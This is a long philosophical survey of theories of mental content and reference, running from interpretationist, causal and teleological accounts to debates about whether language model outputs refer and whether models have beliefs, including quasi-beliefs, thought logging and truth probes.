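In this theory, functions and the causal histories behind them determine what Karl perceives, and reasons determine the rest. This division doesn't end the conflict with causal accounts, because causes also affect which beliefs are reasonable. Suppose a brain in a vat seems to see a tall woman, and a tall woman called Sally happens to be standing in front of the vat. Williamson thought that an interpreter who maximised rationality would have to say that the brain was thinking about Sally. Siantonas replies that it isn't rational to believe of *Sally* that she is tall when Sally has nothing to do with the belief. That is a good reply, but it means that an account of rationality has to answer the causal theorist's question about which causal links matter.

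### Does the theory need so much?

Chalmers, in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, suspects that using substantive rationality to solve the bubble puzzle is "overkill" if Williams has already explained what perception represents. Suppose that Karl's bubble extends for 100 metres, and that his visual system represents some things as one metre apart. If his thoughts use the same symbol for this distance, or one that inherits its content from perception, he can add 200 such distances together and think about something 200 metres away. We can then explain how he thinks about a place outside the bubble without mentioning his reasons for believing anything.

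Williams (2021), in *Reply to Critics*, answers that the symbol itself might have a deviant content, such as a relation that is the same as being one metre apart inside the bubble and different outside it. Everything that has produced the symbol in Karl was inside the bubble, and we can make the bubble large enough to include everything that affected his ancestors. The symbol's history then seems to support both contents equally. Williams says only that there is a "fair chance" of this, and he allows that somebody might find a better account of perception. The difficulty resembles the one about flies and frog food.

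Chalmers also doubts that substantive rationality has anything to do with having beliefs. We can easily imagine people with no morals and, with a little more effort, people who never learn from experience, but it is much harder to imagine someone who rejects the simplest logical inferences. These examples are weaker objections than they seem, because Williams's rule allows for irrational people. It only tells us not to ascribe irrationality without need. Somebody who expected bread to poison him *because* it had always nourished him would refuse to eat it, and we would need to ascribe the strange belief to explain his refusal. But nothing Karl does requires us to say he believes in the bubble.

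Chalmers favours inferentialism. In his version, most symbols get their contents from the inferences people make with them. "And", for instance, means whatever makes the usual inferences with "and" valid. He points out that Williams treats logical and moral concepts in much this way, and asks why he doesn't treat all concepts this way. Williams replies that an inferentialist needs a general way of saying which inferences fix a concept's content, and that he has none to offer for *cat* or *carburettor*. He doesn't need one for his own theory, because he considers all of a person's attitudes together. That makes his theory more widely applicable but harder to check, because it provides no method for working out the content of a particular concept.

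### The demon with a tennis racquet

Suppose Sally sees several red balls turn upwards and concludes that all red balls do. The inference is sensible if her concept picks out redness, but poor if it picks out some bizarre collection of things, because such a collection explains nothing. So Williams can say that her concept picks out redness because this makes her more reasonable. Lewis's preference for natural properties then follows from the principle that people respond to reasons. The philosopher Imogen Dickie objects to Williams's treatment of interpretations that permute references, like Putnam's, arguing that people can think about things even when their reasons have gone wrong.

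According to Williams's account of her objection, Dickie imagines a world in which a demon with a tennis racquet hits the balls upwards whenever it feels like it. Colour has no effect on where they go, so redness explains their movement no better than the bizarre collection does. If the same is true of all Sally's other concepts, Williams loses his reason for preferring the ordinary interpretation. But Sally can see the ball, follow it with her eyes and describe it correctly, so surely she is thinking about it.

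Williams agrees that she is. He says that her belief about red balls is false but justified, because it is the best explanation of what she has seen. He supports this with Alvin Plantinga's account, on which a belief is justified if it comes from a properly working system that aims at true beliefs and reliably produces them in normal circumstances. He admits that this account could count against him, because in the demon's world Sally would do better to look for whatever properties really explain things there, and colour isn't among them. He replies that the demon's world is abnormal, even for someone who has never lived anywhere else.

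Stampe had also appealed to normal conditions, and Fodor asked how to tell which conditions were normal. Williams answers that in a normal world, properties like colour explain some things. But his main argument for this is that Sally's belief seems justified, so his defence is only as strong as that judgement. He also says that he has answered only this example, not the general claim that reasons can fail while reference survives. A causal theorist can explain more briefly that Sally is thinking about the ball because she is watching it.

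### Chance copies and switched symbols

Pautz (2021) agrees that rationality helps determine some basic beliefs, but thinks that Williams neglects consciousness. When Sally looks at a tomato, it seems to her that something red and round is in front of her, and that gives her a reason to believe it. Pautz thinks that an exact copy of Sally formed by chance, like Swampman, would have the same experience and therefore the same reason. But according to Williams's first step, the copy's perceptions represent nothing, because they have no functions.

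Williams accepts this and holds that the copy has no reasons either. He admits that he has to make an effort not to ascribe contents to her. He treats this temptation as the same error as the temptation to say that her experience is *supposed* to come from something red, which is also mistaken if she has no functions. The reply is consistent, but his theory now shares the least popular consequence of teleological theories.

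Pautz next objects to Williams's requirement that every believer have a separate inner state for each basic belief. Williams had adopted it to avoid ascribing beliefs to Blockhead, a robot imagined by Ned Block that behaves just like a person but finds every response in a gigantic table. Pautz replies that the requirement would also exclude a creature with our experiences and behaviour whose brain was a network without such separate states. Williams conceded the point and revised his theory. An interpreter should now find out whether a creature's thinking is organised more like sentences or more like maps, and then choose the most rational interpretation of that kind. Williams still denies that Blockhead has beliefs.

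Pautz has another case, which Williams doesn't discuss in his reply. Suppose your brain's symbols for red and green change places for ten seconds, while your experiences and everything you are disposed to say and do stay the same. If each symbol keeps the content that makes best sense of your life as a whole, then for ten seconds you believe that grass is red. Pautz thinks it's clear that you don't. The case is equally awkward for Fodor, because the symbols would also keep their meanings on his theory.

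Finally, Pautz doubts that thought can come before language in the way Williams supposes. He says an ancestor without language couldn't believe that there are at least 1,920,762,973 people on Earth. Williams imagines someone without language who remembers each sheep that enters a pen and shuts the gate after the eleventh. He sees no reason in principle why, if she can think about eleven sheep, a vastly better memory wouldn't let her think about a billion.

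### Being well placed to know

Siantonas, who wrote his doctoral thesis under Williams, looked for a position between the two theories. He starts from an objection to Williamson. Beatrice lives in Europe before Europeans have seen Australia's black swans, and she believes that all swans are white. If her word "swan" covers only European swans, her belief is true, and she has seen enough of them to know it. If it covers all swans, she is wrong. Williamson's rule therefore favours the narrower meaning. Then reports arrive from Australia, and she immediately agrees that some swans are black. The rule now favours the wider meaning, so it implies that her word has changed its meaning, although she thinks that only her belief has changed.

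We could try to avoid this by counting what she knows over her whole life. But suppose a second Beatrice, exactly like the first, dies before the reports arrive. On that view, her word would have meant something different from the first Beatrice's all along, just because she died sooner. Siantonas thinks that both women always meant swans in general, because both would have responded to the reports in the same way.

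He concludes that the correct interpretation is the one on which a person is *best disposed* to know. The idea comes from Williamson's own account of how we judge beliefs. If you promise to be in London by five and catch a train that should arrive in time, you have behaved well even if the train breaks down. Similarly, if you believe a clock that happens to have stopped, you don't know the time, but you formed your belief in a way that normally gives you knowledge.

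If "swan" covers only European swans, Beatrice has a good habit of generalising from many examples, but also a bad one, since she is ready to say that European swans are black because of what somebody saw in Australia. If the word covers all swans, her generalisation was a little riskier, but her response to the reports is right. She is better disposed to know on the second interpretation, so it is the correct one. Jackman would reach the same result by asking which of her commitments she would give up.

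Beatrice's case separates Siantonas from Williamson but not from Williams, who could equally say that the wider meaning makes her response to the reports more reasonable. To separate his view from Williams's, Siantonas needs a different kind of case. On one standard of rationality, people should believe whatever their evidence makes probable. Since a mathematical truth follows from any evidence, a lucky guess about how many prime numbers there are below 100 is rational by that standard. A habit of making such guesses is a poor way to acquire knowledge, so Siantonas can reject it. Williamson can too, because the guesser doesn't know the answer. And Williams needn't accept that standard. If he keeps Plantinga's, which already requires beliefs to come from a system that is reliable in normal circumstances, it is hard to find a case on which he and Siantonas would disagree.

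Siantonas also has an argument that doesn't depend on cases. A representation aims at truth. A belief is a representation that we keep for some time, so it aims at truth that will last, which is knowledge. A mind keeps producing beliefs in many circumstances, so it aims to be good at producing knowledge. He compares a mind to a cello, which we judge by the music it normally helps a player to make, not by one evening with a bad orchestra. The picture is attractive, though someone who thinks that beliefs aim only at truth will reject the second step.

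Like Williams, Siantonas relies on a notion of what is normal. Critics of the notion have pointed out that lies and stopped clocks are common. He replies that "normal" doesn't mean frequent. A clock that shows the right time is doing what clocks do, whereas one that shows the wrong time needs a special explanation, such as a broken spring. It can be true that a family normally meets at Christmas even if a snowstorm or an illness has prevented it in most years.

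He uses this notion to distinguish the two drugs. When Lucy seems to see a person, the normal explanation is that light from that person has reached her eyes. With the first drug, this is true of the experience she attends to, and without the hallucinations she would know about Helen. With the second drug, her experience has nothing to do with Helen, and such an experience might normally come from any woman who looked similar. So Lucy is thinking about Helen only in the first case. A causal theorist can accept all this and add that the explanation works because it describes how seeing someone normally causes thoughts about them. Siantonas can still cite Princeling and the number seven, since nobody has seen either.

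## What the words of language models refer to, 2021–2026

A program that has learned only from text can produce endless sentences about people, though it has never seen anybody. A language model assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next in a text, using patterns it learned from an enormous amount of human writing. To reply, it selects a likely next piece, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

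Suppose a reply contains the sentence "Peano was the first to state these axioms." The axioms are the basic principles of arithmetic named after the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano, such as the principle that every whole number has another one right after it. Suppose too that the German mathematician Richard Dedekind stated them first.

A truth-maximising interpreter who has only this sentence as evidence will say that "Peano" refers to Dedekind, because that makes the sentence true. She may change her mind if the model would also produce "Peano was Italian" and "Peano taught in Turin", which are true of Peano and false of Dedekind. So her answer depends on how much of the model's output she counts, as it did with Petra's opinions about Gödel.

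A causal theorist who thinks a model can inherit a name will say that the sentence is about Peano and is false. People who knew Peano passed his name on to later mathematicians, who put it into textbooks, and the training text includes textbooks. Someone who thinks a model can't inherit names may say that "Peano" refers to nobody here, so the sentence is neither true nor false.

This last answer has an awkward consequence. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, point out that if a model wrote a biography of Peano, we would want to call some parts true and others false. We couldn't do that unless the biography referred to Peano or was at least about him.

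### Ants, Lucy and the training text

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever gave an early causal account of AI output in their 2021 book *Making AI Intelligible*. They thought existing theories of reference were too closely tied to human speakers and needed revising. As Lederman and Mahowald explain in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Cappelen and Dever proposed assigning meanings to a system's output so as to maximise the *interpreter's* knowledge. Williamson's rule instead maximises the knowledge of the person being interpreted. On Cappelen and Dever's rule, the training text matters because it makes the output a source of knowledge for its readers.

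Lederman and Mahowald object that too many things would count as meaningful under this rule. A frog might evolve to croak only on nights before rain, with a croak that sounds like the English word "rain". A listener could learn about the next day's weather from the croak, but the frog wouldn't have used an English word.

In *Do Language Models Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue for a different link. They imagine ants at a picnic whose trail happens to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Lucy, who is taking a logic class, texts the same words. All she knows about Peano comes from a one-sentence article that made the same false claim. Her message is still about Peano, and it is false, whereas the ants haven't said anything.

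Lucy can't tell Peano from other logicians and has had no experience of him, but Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that she can refer to him because she belongs to a speech community whose use of the name goes back to him. They apply the same reasoning to models. A model receives only words in training, but people have already used those words to talk about things, so the text's history connects it to those things. The model must also belong to the speech community, and they think it probably does, mainly because it takes part in conversation in fairly ordinary ways.

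Mandelkern and Linzen also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen, which he has somehow learned to use well. Most people would say that Izzy's "Peano" refers to Peano. But Izzy also writes "Get me out of here!", and we naturally assume that he means it. He seems to have intentions, and it is doubtful that a model does. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model could have even a minimal intention to use words as its community does, and they consider this the most promising point for a sceptic to challenge.

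### What the intention was for

Kripke's causal chain depends on each new speaker's intention to use a name as others do, so a causal account seems to fail for language models if they have no mental states. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, assumes that they have none at all and tries to do without the intention.

Like Devitt, Koch thinks that a speaker needs this intention only when she learns the name. Afterwards she only has to avoid forming an intention to use it differently, and something without intentions meets that condition automatically. But when she learns the name, something has to keep her future use in line with other people's past use. Koch thinks that an intention does this in people and that design does it in language models, because engineers build models to apply words "in just the same way" as the training text does. He therefore claims that the training process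 itself is the link that passes on the reference the words already had.

He adds that this is true of the models people actually build, but that someone could build one to depart from ordinary usage. He limits his claim to what a model's words refer to and takes no position on whether a model can have anyone in mind. He thinks the argument also works on Evans's and Devitt's versions of the causal theory and extends from names to many words for kinds.

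In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green doubts that models use words in exactly the same way as people. A model represents words as lists of numbers based on how they are distributed in text, and we have no good reason to think children learn words that way. The training text may also include someone's description of a beach ball in front of her as red, but a model without senses can't see a ball and describe it as she did.

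These differences are real, but Koch can concede them because he needs only the reference to stay the same. A woman blind from birth can't describe a ball as red by looking at it either, but her word "red" still refers to the colour. Koch could therefore drop the claim about "just the same way".

Green offers a different argument for much the same conclusion. J. L. Austin used the term "phatic act" for uttering words as words of a certain language with a certain grammar. Green can utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" ("The dog barks") without knowing what it means, while still being sensitive to its having a noun and a verb. He has still produced Swahili words, and "mbwa" still refers to dogs. Dust that happened to settle in the shape of that sentence would not form words. Models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words have their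 usual meanings.

Green's appeal to grammar has the advantage of covering words like "if" and "every", which nobody introduced by pointing at anything. But grammar can't determine what the words refer to. Suppose engineers on Earth and Twin Earth each train a model on texts from 1750, and the texts match letter for letter. The two models will be sensitive to the same grammar, but if Putnam is right, one produces a word for H₂O and the other a word for XYZ. To explain the difference, Green has to say which language each model is using, and he can only learn that from the history of the texts.

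### Copies and new sentences

Even if a model can inherit the words "Peano" and "axioms", perhaps nobody had written the whole sentence before. Lederman and Mahowald explain how a new sentence could also get its meaning from the training text. They start with a case in which the wind blows a page of a biography of Shakespeare into a faulty photocopier. Each "Shakespeare" on the copy refers to the poet, although no one intended to make a copy. They call this derivative reference. On this view, a model doesn't have to join Kripke's chain as a new speaker, because its words are more like further copies of the ones people wrote.

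A very simple model could pick words at random from its training text. Each word would be a copy of a word someone wrote and would refer to the same thing as the original. But if the words happened to form "Shakespeare was born in 1564", Lederman and Mahowald don't think the sentence would mean anything, because the order of its words would be an accident.

A program that swaps the names in a sentence for others might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564". The new sentence is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the grammar of its input. Lederman and Mahowald argue that modern language models preserve something more demanding than grammar: whether a person could understand the text. Models trained on intelligible writing nearly always produce intelligible writing, and models trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

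Baggio and Murphy object to the idea that a model's inputs are words with histories. Before training, software splits the text into pieces that often aren't words. The software they discuss splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and nobody has a history of using "lessness" to talk about anything. Lederman and Mahowald's photocopier example suggests a reply. A copier responds to patches of ink rather than words, but it still reproduces words reliably. On this reply, the process as a whole has to preserve words, and it can do that while working on smaller pieces.

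### Why not oxygen?

In 2025, *Computational Linguistics* published Ostertag's *Language Models and Externalism*, a reply to Mandelkern and Linzen. Ostertag attacks the assumption that a word's history is enough to fix its reference. He argues that the explanation of why "water" refers to H₂O depends on what we are contrasting H₂O with. History explains why the word refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, because H₂O played a part in the history of our word and XYZ didn't. But history doesn't explain why the word refers to H₂O and not to *oxygen*, because wherever H₂O played a part in the word's history, oxygen did too.

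We might add that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who never call pure oxygen "water". Ostertag replies that chemists use the word in several ways. A chemist who wants warm water to keep a reaction at the right temperature will accept ordinary water, but in an isotope-sensitive experiment she would mean something more specific. Speakers would then have to defer to the right class of uses, which is hard to explain without mentioning their beliefs or abilities.

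Devitt and Sterelny faced this difficulty in explaining how a name refers to a cat and not to its front half, and Ostertag is right that history alone doesn't remove it. But the difficulty concerns how words first get their reference. People were already using "water" for H₂O before anyone trained a model, however they managed it, so the model only has to preserve that connection.

Ostertag doubts that it can. He follows Kripke in holding that each link in a chain of speakers depends on an intention, and he isn't convinced that models have intentions. He accepts that their words could in principle refer if models can have the right intentions, or if reference doesn't require deference to other speakers. His argument about oxygen therefore refutes the idea that history explains everything, but not Koch, who says what could replace the intention.

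### Words don't refer, people do

Baggio and Murphy object to causal accounts more generally. They are internalists, who think that meaning depends on what goes on in a speaker's mind, not on links between words and the world. They say that causal accounts at best cover names and words for natural kinds. The history of a word like "democracy" doesn't lead back to a thing that somebody once pointed at. If a model produces the word "here", it isn't clear what place the word could refer to.

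This is a fair warning against generalising from "Peano" to the whole language, but it doesn't show that "Peano" fails to refer. Baggio and Murphy have a further argument for that: words never refer by themselves, and people refer by using them, with the help of intentions and a mental picture of the world. They think Lucy's message and the ants' trail give a reader the same data, and that we treat them differently because we suspect Lucy was trying to tell us something.

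They still want to say that a model's biography of Peano contains mistakes, so they propose that a model's text can be *about* something without referring to it. On their view, a model's summary of a physics paper is about electrons if the same text would have been about electrons had a person written it.

By this test, the model's sentence is about Peano if a person who wrote it would have been writing about Peano. But that brings back the question about Petra and Gödel. If a person's "Peano" referred to whoever first stated the axioms, the model's sentence would be about Dedekind. Their proposal explains what a model's output is about in terms of what human writing is about, but it doesn't explain what the human writing is about.

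### Bats, briefcases and missing intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go further than Ostertag. They argue that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has the right intentions, and that models lack them. They conclude that a model's output has no literal meaning, though they accept that people can get true beliefs and even knowledge from it.

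Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous sentences. Suppose Sita sees something in the window, takes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, and they take her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think what she said is false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though the circumstances strongly favoured the other meaning.

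Pronouns raise the same problem, as in "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Most readers will suppose that Maya was wearing the glasses, but readers who know that Sita can't see far without hers may suppose that Sita was. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that only the speaker's intention can settle whom "she" refers to, so nothing would settle it if a model produced these sentences.

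They argue more generally that marks and sounds have no meaning of their own. People could have used the same marks for anything, and even now "boot" means footwear in Toronto but can mean part of a car in London. Conventions connect words with meanings, but the speaker's intention is needed to determine which convention applies on a given occasion.

These examples show that a speaker's intention can override the context, but they leave open whether context helps determine reference when there is no intention. If a model produces the sentence about the bat in a story about a cave, it does so partly because of training texts about flying animals, and a causal theorist can say that this makes the word "bat" refer to animals. Green discusses a model trained on texts about two Aristotles, the philosopher and the shipping magnate. He allows that context may settle which one an output refers to,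 and that sometimes nothing will.

In those unsettled cases, the sentence has two possible meanings and nothing determines which is correct. This differs from the case of the ants' trail, which has no meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's stronger conclusion depends on the general argument that no convention applies without an intention. Koch would reject that argument because he thinks training on English can make a model's words English words.

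### What training rewards

If intentions aren't available, biological theories of content suggest training as another substitute. Training repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model to give better results, which is loosely like natural selection or learning from rewards.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière made a proposal of this kind in 2023. They especially emphasized a stage after initial training, in which people compare a model's replies and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind people prefer. If people prefer accurate replies, this stage could give some of the model's internal states the function of carrying information about the world. A state that helps produce accurate replies about Peano could then refer to him, and an inaccurate reply would fail to meet the standard established in training.

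The question we asked about the frog also applies to this standard. Suppose the people comparing replies all believe that Peano stated the axioms first. They will reward the false sentence, so perhaps the state's function is to produce what people *think* is true about Peano, in which case nothing went wrong when the model produced that sentence. A similar problem arises in the first stage of training, where the model succeeds if it predicts the next word, whether or not the text is true. A defender could answer that the false sentence was rewarded only because people believed it was true of Peano. That would help to explain why the state concerns Peano and not Dedekind, but it makes the reference depend on whom the people comparing replies were thinking of.

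Lederman and Mahowald object that models that have never gone through the second stage also produce text that seems meaningful. It would be strange if "Peano" referred to nobody in such a model's output, then began to refer to Peano after people had compared the model's replies.

### A name with no history

The accounts so far concern names that people were already using, but Lederman and Mahowald found a case that doesn't fit. They asked ChatGPT (GPT-4) to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name, and give true facts about the person without revealing who it was. It came up with "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, became increasingly paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Maximilien Robespierre. But if the model did the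 task properly, nobody had ever called Robespierre that, so the model had no earlier use of the name to copy or chain of reference to inherit.

They call this the novel reference problem. In a second version, the model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names the parts and describes the picture using those names. The parts didn't exist until the model drew them, so nobody could have referred to them before.

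Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people whose intentions might connect the new name with Robespierre. The first group compared replies during training, but the objection about models without that stage applies again.

The second group is the designers. A thermometer can display a temperature that nobody has thought about, and its reading is still about that temperature because its makers intended all its readings to work that way. Lederman and Mahowald reply that two teams might build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other only to measure how probable various sentences are. They find it odd to say that only the chatbot's words mean anything. I find this less odd than they do. If someone builds an ornament that happens to be physically identical to a thermometer, its needle doesn't represent the temperature, at least until somebody uses it as a thermometer.

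The third candidate is the user, who may intend the new name to refer to whoever fits the description. But a random prompt generator might produce the same request by chance, and Lederman and Mahowald think "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre. The fourth is the reader, as in Cappelen and Dever's account. Lederman and Mahowald think this is the best of the four, but it has to explain why the reader can give meaning to the model's words and not to the frog's croak.

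Kripke allowed people to introduce a name by description. On the usual account, the person who does this has to intend the name to refer to whoever fits the description. Koch suggests that a model could also introduce a name this way, but Koch's substitute for that intention doesn't help here, because it keeps a model's use of a name in line with earlier use, and a new name has no earlier use.

Lederman and Mahowald therefore consider whether the model has intentions of its own. They turn to interpretationism because it makes such intentions easier to establish than most other theories do. In their version, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation makes accurate predictions, covers a wide range of circumstances and is easy to use. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground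 predicts nothing, since we have no independent way to tell when apples want this. The desire for coffee, by contrast, explains a good deal about when people buy it.

Suppose we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history and then ask about Lu. It may reply that Lu teaches students and reads French. In principle we could explain this reply using the numbers inside the model, but nobody could use such an explanation to make quick predictions. It is much easier to suppose that the model believes what we told it and has some general beliefs about history professors.

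Anyone who accepts this has to accept that it takes fairly little to have attitudes. It doesn't require consciousness, or a separate inner state for each belief, and Lederman and Mahowald mention that on many views even sardines have beliefs. Whether a model has beliefs would also depend on how it behaves overall. It could have beliefs and still give some false or inconsistent replies, but if its replies about everything were wildly inconsistent, it would have none. Whether actual models believe what they say is a further question, and Lederman and Mahowald claim only that novel names are some evidence that models have attitudes. They also have some sympathy for the alternative view that these new names don't refer.

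In their solution, charitable interpretation determines what the model intends, and Kripke's causal account then explains how that intention attaches a name to a person. The solution works for "Marion Starlight" only if the best interpretation ascribes a definite intention to the model. Much of what the model wrote also fits Louis de Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee as Robespierre and went to the guillotine on the same day. An interpreter would need to know how the model would continue the conversation, for instance whether it would accept "Saint-Just" as a correct guess. If it would accept either man, depending on which name the user tried first, the interpreter has no reason to say that it meant Robespierre.

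## Whether language models have beliefs with fixed content, 2022–2026

An interpreter deciding whether a model meant Robespierre has to consider what else the model would write and to assume that it has intentions. David Chalmers, who defended inferentialism against Williams, has proposed a way to consider what else the model would write without settling whether it has intentions.

### Quasi-beliefs

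In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers says that a system has a quasi-belief that p if we can interpret its behaviour, on an appropriate scheme, as that of something that believes p. He defines quasi-desires in the same way. An interpretationist would accept this condition as an account of belief itself, but Chalmers uses it only to define a new term. Someone who thinks that belief requires consciousness can therefore still agree that a model quasi-believes that Paris is in France.

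The condition for having a quasi-belief is easy to meet. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes a passage in which Chalmers calls quasi-beliefs "cheap" and gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner with a map, which we can interpret as believing that the apartment takes up a certain space and wanting to cross that space.

Congdon objects that a model's quasi-beliefs may be too fragile to be worth ascribing, since they reverse at once if a user steers the model into playing a villain. Congdon thinks we are then describing a prediction about what a character would say, not a psychological state. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) calls this kind of argument the robustness strategy, because it relies on how easily humanlike behaviour in models breaks down. Chalmers replies to a similar worry that a core of consistent behaviour is enough, and that a model lacks quasi-beliefs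 about matters on which it is inconsistent. An actor who plays a villain keeps his own beliefs, and we know this because he drops the villain's opinions when the play ends. To say the same of a model, we would need to know whether anything in it persists from one role to the next.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) infer a single hidden number from a model's outputs, treat it as a degree of belief, and test whether it helps an observer predict the model's responses to new prompts. For example, if several answers suggest that a model gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.8, that number should help predict whether the model recommends an umbrella or advises a user to bet on a dry day. They conclude that belief is a useful way to describe highly capable models, and that the predictions generally improve as models become more capable.

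That is good evidence for quasi-beliefs, but it is evidence for beliefs only if interpretationism is true or the behaviour indicates something else that belief requires. A single number also measures at most how strongly a model holds something true, not what it holds true.

### Solving for a model's beliefs

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, wants researchers to look inside models as well. He calls explaining a system by its attitudes propositional interpretability, and he presents this project as a new version of Lewis's problem about Karl, with computational facts in place of physical ones. These include the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and its activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a text.

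Lewis admitted that nobody could carry out his task in practice, because nobody knows enough about a person's brain. Researchers can, however, have nearly complete knowledge of a model, so Chalmers sets them the practical goal of "thought logging", or recording a system's attitudes as they change. The log of a chess program might list the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. A complete log may be impossible, because anything that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers would therefore settle for logging the active or most important attitudes.

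*AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses language agents, which use a language model to choose actions and store notes in ordinary English. It suggests that the best candidate for an agent's belief that p is a stored sentence that means that p. But an agent might store a sentence and never act on it. Chalmers similarly warns that the reasoning a model writes out before answering often misstates why it gave that answer.

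An interpreter of a model needs a rule for choosing among interpretations, just as Karl's interpreter does. Chalmers doesn't mention charity in this paper. His closest principle is that a system that desires something will do what it believes will bring that thing about, which he calls "plausibly constitutive" of believing and desiring. This is a form of structural rationality, so on its own it would allow Sally to want the rock to hit her and to believe that stepping aside would turn it round.

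Chalmers has other ways to exclude such interpretations. He says theories of content usually appeal to the *information* a state carries, which depends on what causes it, or to its *use*, which depends on what it causes. If a pattern of activations occurs when a text mentions cats, and amplifying it makes the model write about cats, we have two reasons to think it represents cats.

Even complete knowledge of a model's internal states may not show whether its beliefs are about H₂O or XYZ. Chalmers suggests adding facts about the model's environment to the interpreter's evidence. The interpreter could instead attribute only content that depends solely on the model's internal states, and write "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". That would make interpretation easier, but it sets aside the question that divides causal theorists from their opponents. It's also unclear what "around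 here" refers to for a program that may run in several data centres at once.

### How a truth probe works

The truth probe is the technique that bears most directly on belief. It is a separate, much simpler program that researchers train to predict, from a model's activations, whether the sentence the model is processing is true.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." A model processes a sentence in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for each piece of the text. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model with 32 layers, the list has 4,096 numbers. The researchers record the list at the final full stop, because by then the model has taken in the whole sentence. They label the sentence 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and do the same for many others. Then they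 subtract the average list from each one and train a probe at each layer:

probability that the sentence is true = σ(w · h)

Here h is the adjusted list for one sentence, which the probe receives instead of the words, and w is a list of the same length learned in training. To calculate w · h, we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the results. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. If the lists had only two entries, with w = (2, −1) and h = (1, 0.5), the total would be 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and the probability about 0.82. We can picture w as a direction in space, where sentences further along it score higher.

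Training selects the direction w that best fits the labels, which record whether each sentence is true rather than whether the model believes it. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 sentences and wrong about the other 20. A probe that read its beliefs perfectly would match only 80 labels. If another direction tracked what encyclopedias say and matched 95, training would select that one instead. A researcher who treats the selected direction as a record of the model's beliefs must therefore assume that the model's beliefs about the training sentences are mostly true. The researcher is then using truth-maximising charity to choose among directions, as Wilson's interpreter used it to choose among individuals.

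The assumption is reasonable for sentences about Paris. A researcher can begin with easy facts, as Davidson's interpreter began with remarks about rain, and then apply the probe to harder sentences, where a high score for a falsehood would suggest a false belief. But the direction has to keep the same meaning for the harder sentences. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out that labels such as "reasonableness" or "being widely believed by experts" might fit the same data about as well as "true" does. Since experts agree that Paris is in France, we can't use sentences like that one to tell whether the probe has found truth or expert opinion.

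### Four conditions on a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for saying that something inside a model represents its beliefs:

- **Accuracy:** the representation is generally right where we would expect the system to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** what it marks as true fits together, so that it doesn't also mark the denials as true.
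- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it in producing output.

They argue that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough on its own. Suppose, for example, that a representation assigns 0.9 to "Paris is in France" and 0.1 to its negation. The two numbers add up to 1, as coherent probabilities should, but they would still add up to 1 if we swapped them. We could detect the swap by looking at sentences with "and", because a conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts. But a representation of what some well-informed encyclopedia says could pass that test too, since it could also be perfectly coherent.

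Uniformity requires a model to represent truth in the same way across topics, much as Quine's translator gave each word the same meaning in every sentence. Without this constraint, a researcher could choose a new direction for each topic and interpret the model as right about almost anything. Herrmann and Levinstein say that uniformity comes in degrees, and that a highly uniform representation would let us discover what a model believes in domains where we have no labels.

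To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers change the activations and see how the model's output changes. The best-known test used a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) report in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that probes identified whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When researchers altered the activations so that a black piece became a white one, the model's moves suited the altered board, which showed that the model used what the probe had found.

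A representation can pass such a test on some prompts and fail it on others. Chalmers describes research in which an edited model said that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome and advised people who wanted to see it to fly there, but didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed that the tower was in Rome would normally do both.

### Probes on new material

Researchers usually report a probe's performance as an AUROC score, which is the chance that the probe will rate a randomly chosen true sentence above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe that guesses scores 0.5, and a probe that rates every false sentence above every true one scores 0.

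Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about cities and tested them on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." The probes were almost perfect on plain statements from layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct onward, but their score on negated statements was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10. We would expect this if those layers encoded the association between "Paris" and "France" but not yet the effect of "not".

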